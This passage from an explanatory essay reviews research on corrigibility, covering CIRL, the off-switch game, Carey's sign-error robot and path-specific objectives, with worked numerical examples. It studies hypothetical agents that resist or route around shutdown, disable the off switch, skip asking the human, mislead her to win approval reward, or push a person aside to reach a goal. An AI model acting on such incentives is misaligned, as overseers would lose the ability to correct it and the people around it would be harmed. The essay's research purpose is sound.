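In the first row, the standard agent asks a question whose answer it already knows, because only the recorded answer counts. In the second, it avoids asking because the answer would replace a half-banker goal with a harder one. The result in the last row depends on the decision to treat the mother as the authority, and the standard agent would do better if the father's answer were correct.

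The counterfactual also makes the agent less corrigible. If the mother changes her mind after watching the agent work, the agent still pursues the goal she would have given it before. Armstrong and colleagues concede that a process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. A designer who wants an uninfluenceable process therefore has to settle a great deal in advance.

### A fixed goal that only the human knows

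*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) treats the goal as a fact about the world that is fixed from the start. It defines a game, CIRL, in which a human and a robot both receive the reward $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$. The reward depends on the state, both players' actions and a parameter $\theta$ that never changes and that only the human knows. The paper proves that some optimal pair of policies depends only on the current state, the robot's belief about $\theta$ and, for the human, $\theta$ itself, so given the current state, the history matters only through that belief.

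In one of their examples, $\theta$ is the value of a paperclip and $1-\theta$ the value of a staple. The human first makes two items, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose $\theta$ is 0.52 and the robot initially considers all values between 0 and 1 equally likely. If the human works as though she were alone, she makes two paperclips. The robot concludes that $\theta$ is above 0.5, which raises its average estimate to 0.75, and makes 90 paperclips. These are worth 46.8 to her, while 50 of each would be worth 50. If both understand that making one of each means the two values are nearly equal, she can do that at a loss of only 0.04, and the robot then makes 50 of each.

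The robot has no reason to distort her demonstration, because $\theta$ stays at 0.52 whatever she does. But if its reward used the $\theta$ estimated from the record, the robot would score 67.5 after two paperclips and 50 after a mixed pair, so it would gain by nudging her towards an extreme choice.

### When does the robot wait?

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, apply this idea to shutdown. A robot can carry out an action with unknown value $U$ to the human, switch itself off for a value of 0, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the human can allow the action or switch the robot off. A rational human who knows $U$ allows the action only if $U$ is at least 0, so waiting is worth $\mathbb{E}[\max(U, 0)]$. The robot's gain from waiting, compared with its best alternative, is

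$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)] - \max(\mathbb{E}[U], 0) = \min\big(\mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)],\ \mathbb{E}[\max(-U,0)]\big) \ge 0.$$

The gain from waiting is positive whenever the robot is unsure whether the action is good or bad. Suppose $U$ is 10 with probability 60% and −5 otherwise. Acting is worth $6 - 2 = 4$, switching off is worth 0, and waiting is worth 6, because the human blocks the action when $U$ is −5. If the robot already knows $U$, the gain is zero and it has no reason to wait.

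The result depends on the press being informative. If lightning operated the switch, waiting would be worth a fraction of $\mathbb{E}[U]$ and could never beat the better of the other two options. Human mistakes also weaken the result because they make the press less informative. If the human makes the wrong choice with probability $\varepsilon$, waiting is worth $6 - 8\varepsilon$, so the robot should wait only if $\varepsilon$ is below 25%. If the robot is 95% sure that the action is good, the limit on $\varepsilon$ falls to about 2.6%. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the child an off switch.

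A robot with another source of information may also prefer not to wait for the human. If the human errs 10% of the time, waiting is worth 5.2, while disabling the switch, finding out $U$ by other means and then deciding is worth 6. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this limitation of their model, in which the human's decision is the only evidence available.

Suppose the designer rewards approval instead, giving the robot 10 points whenever the human allows the action. An honest robot averages 6 points, and one that misleads her into always allowing the action gets 10. Under the original reward, misleading her would lower the robot's average from 6 to 4, because she would no longer block the bad cases.

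### A sign error

The guarantee assumes that the robot has the right formula for how $\theta$ affects the reward. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example in which this assumption fails. A robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth $2 - 52\theta$, where $\theta$ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. One robot in ten has the sign wrong and uses $2 + 52\theta$. It values the risky action at 2 or 54, so it always takes that action, whatever it believes about $\theta$. When $\theta$ is 1, which happens for such a robot in 5% of all cases, the true result is −50. These cases contribute −2.5 to the average, and the other 95% contribute at most 1.9, so the average is negative and the human does better without the robot.

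The faulty robot carries on even when the human tells it to shut down. Under its formula, shutting down is never the best choice for any value of $\theta$, so it treats the command as a random mistake that tells it nothing about $\theta$. The robot has no reason to manipulate the human here, because nothing she says could change its decision.

Carey then adds code that always obeys a shutdown command. The human can order the safe action and shut down any robot that starts the risky one, for an average of 0.9. But if the faulty robot can find a route on which the command isn't available, it takes it. Carey recommends a small shutdown module that people can verify separately, and a robot with no reason to remove it. A robot that was also unsure about the sign could learn from the command, but a designer would have to include that uncertainty for every possible mistake.

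### When each side knows something the other doesn't

Even with the right formula, a robot may have good reasons not to wait. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an assistant that has code for deleting files. The human knows her operating system's version, and the assistant knows whether the code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

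| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always waits, the human should allow the code only on version 2.0, for an average of $(-1+5)/4 = 1$. The assistant does better if it runs legacy code without asking and waits only when the code is modern. The human then knows that a request means modern code, and the average rises to $(3 - 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75$.

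Garber and colleagues prove that always waiting can be optimal for the assistant if the human's observations contain everything relevant in the assistant's. But giving the human more information can make the assistant wait less. In a variant with three versions, always waiting is optimal when the human sees only the first digit of the version number, but when she sees the whole number, the assistant should run one type of code without asking.

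If the assistant can describe everything it has observed, always waiting is again an optimal policy. In the table above, the human could then allow only the two good combinations, for an average payoff of 2. A channel that carries only part of the information can instead make the assistant wait less often. Waiting less doesn't harm the human in the model, because the assistant skips the question only when this raises their shared payoff. But if the assistant has the wrong payoffs, as in Carey's example, skipping the question is dangerous because the human loses the chance to object.

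### A preference that depends on the order

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) extends the off-switch game to a robot that learns from a human's choices between options. She may be unable to compare two options because one is better for privacy and the other for speed. If she must choose anyway, she may choose differently on different days, and the robot will treat this inconsistency as error. A robot that ignores its own uncertainty then never defers to her. Letting her answer "I can't compare these" removes this problem.

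For shutdown, they assume the value of being on or off is separate from the value of the task. They prove that the robot can then obey both "shut down" and "stay on" for every task only if the value of being off depends on which order the human gave. A fixed value for being off would make the robot either resist some shutdowns or cause some. The order must therefore be part of the objective's input, either in the history or as one extra bit in the state.

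A large bonus for obeying works if the total task reward has a known limit. With a bonus of 12 and up to 5 points per task, a robot with two tasks obeys, but one with three tasks could gain 15 by disobeying. Benavoli and colleagues therefore put obedience first in a lexicographic order, as Nayebi does with deference utility, so that no number of tasks can outweigh it. The word "requires" in their title is too strong for a robot with a fixed number of tasks, because a finite bonus is enough.

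In this model, the order arrives before the robot acts, so the robot can't influence it. If it could, it would score the same for obeying either order, so it would prefer the one that let it earn more from its task. For example, if the robot had to stay on to finish a task worth 10, it would have a reason to talk its owner out of a shutdown.

### Credit only by approved routes

A designer can also leave the agent able to influence its teacher but give it no credit for doing so. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, call part of the world *delicate* if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to manipulate, such as a person's political beliefs. They score an action $a$ by the total reward it would bring if the delicate part $Z$ developed as it would have under a default action $\bar a$:

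$$U(a, Z_{\bar a}).$$

In their example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns a reward of 1 and the short way earns 10, but a person is blocking the short way. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river to get past. Under the path-specific objective, the calculation assumes that the person is still on the path, so pushing them gains nothing and the agent takes the long way. If the person falls in by accident, the agent takes the short way.

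A final-state objective can't make this distinction, because in both cases the person ends up in the river and the agent at the ice cream. A score for the recorded history can't make it either. Suppose the default action is to stand still, and a gust of wind would have blown the person into the river at the moment the agent barged them. The recorded states and actions are the same with or without the gust, but when the agent chooses its first action, the plan is worth 10 with the gust and 0 without it. The objective that assigns these values is therefore counterfactual-dependent.

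It also differs from a side-effect penalty, because the agent is not penalized for changing the delicate part. If barging saved time for some other reason, the agent would still do it. If the designer used the person's actual position in the calculation, the agent would again have its original reason to barge.

For a reward learner, the delicate part can be the reward function itself, and Farquhar and colleagues show that uninfluenceable learning is then a special case of their method. If the default is the goal's present value, the agent has no reason to manipulate the teacher, but it also has no reason to ask her anything. On the career grid, an agent frozen at "half banker, half doctor" would go straight for the money. An agent scored by what the mother would say still benefits from finding out what that is. Calculating such counterfactuals over several steps requires a simulator or extra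 assumptions, because experiments alone can't reveal them.

The method is safe only if the delicate part is *stable*, that is, if an agent is unlikely to damage it without trying. Farquhar and colleagues tested this with a simulated recommendation system whose users grew more interested in whatever it showed them. Path-specific training slowed the drift in users' preferences with little loss of accuracy, but didn't stop it. Even random recommendations caused some drift. An agent with no reason to steer its teacher could likewise change her answers by accident, through the way it words its questions.
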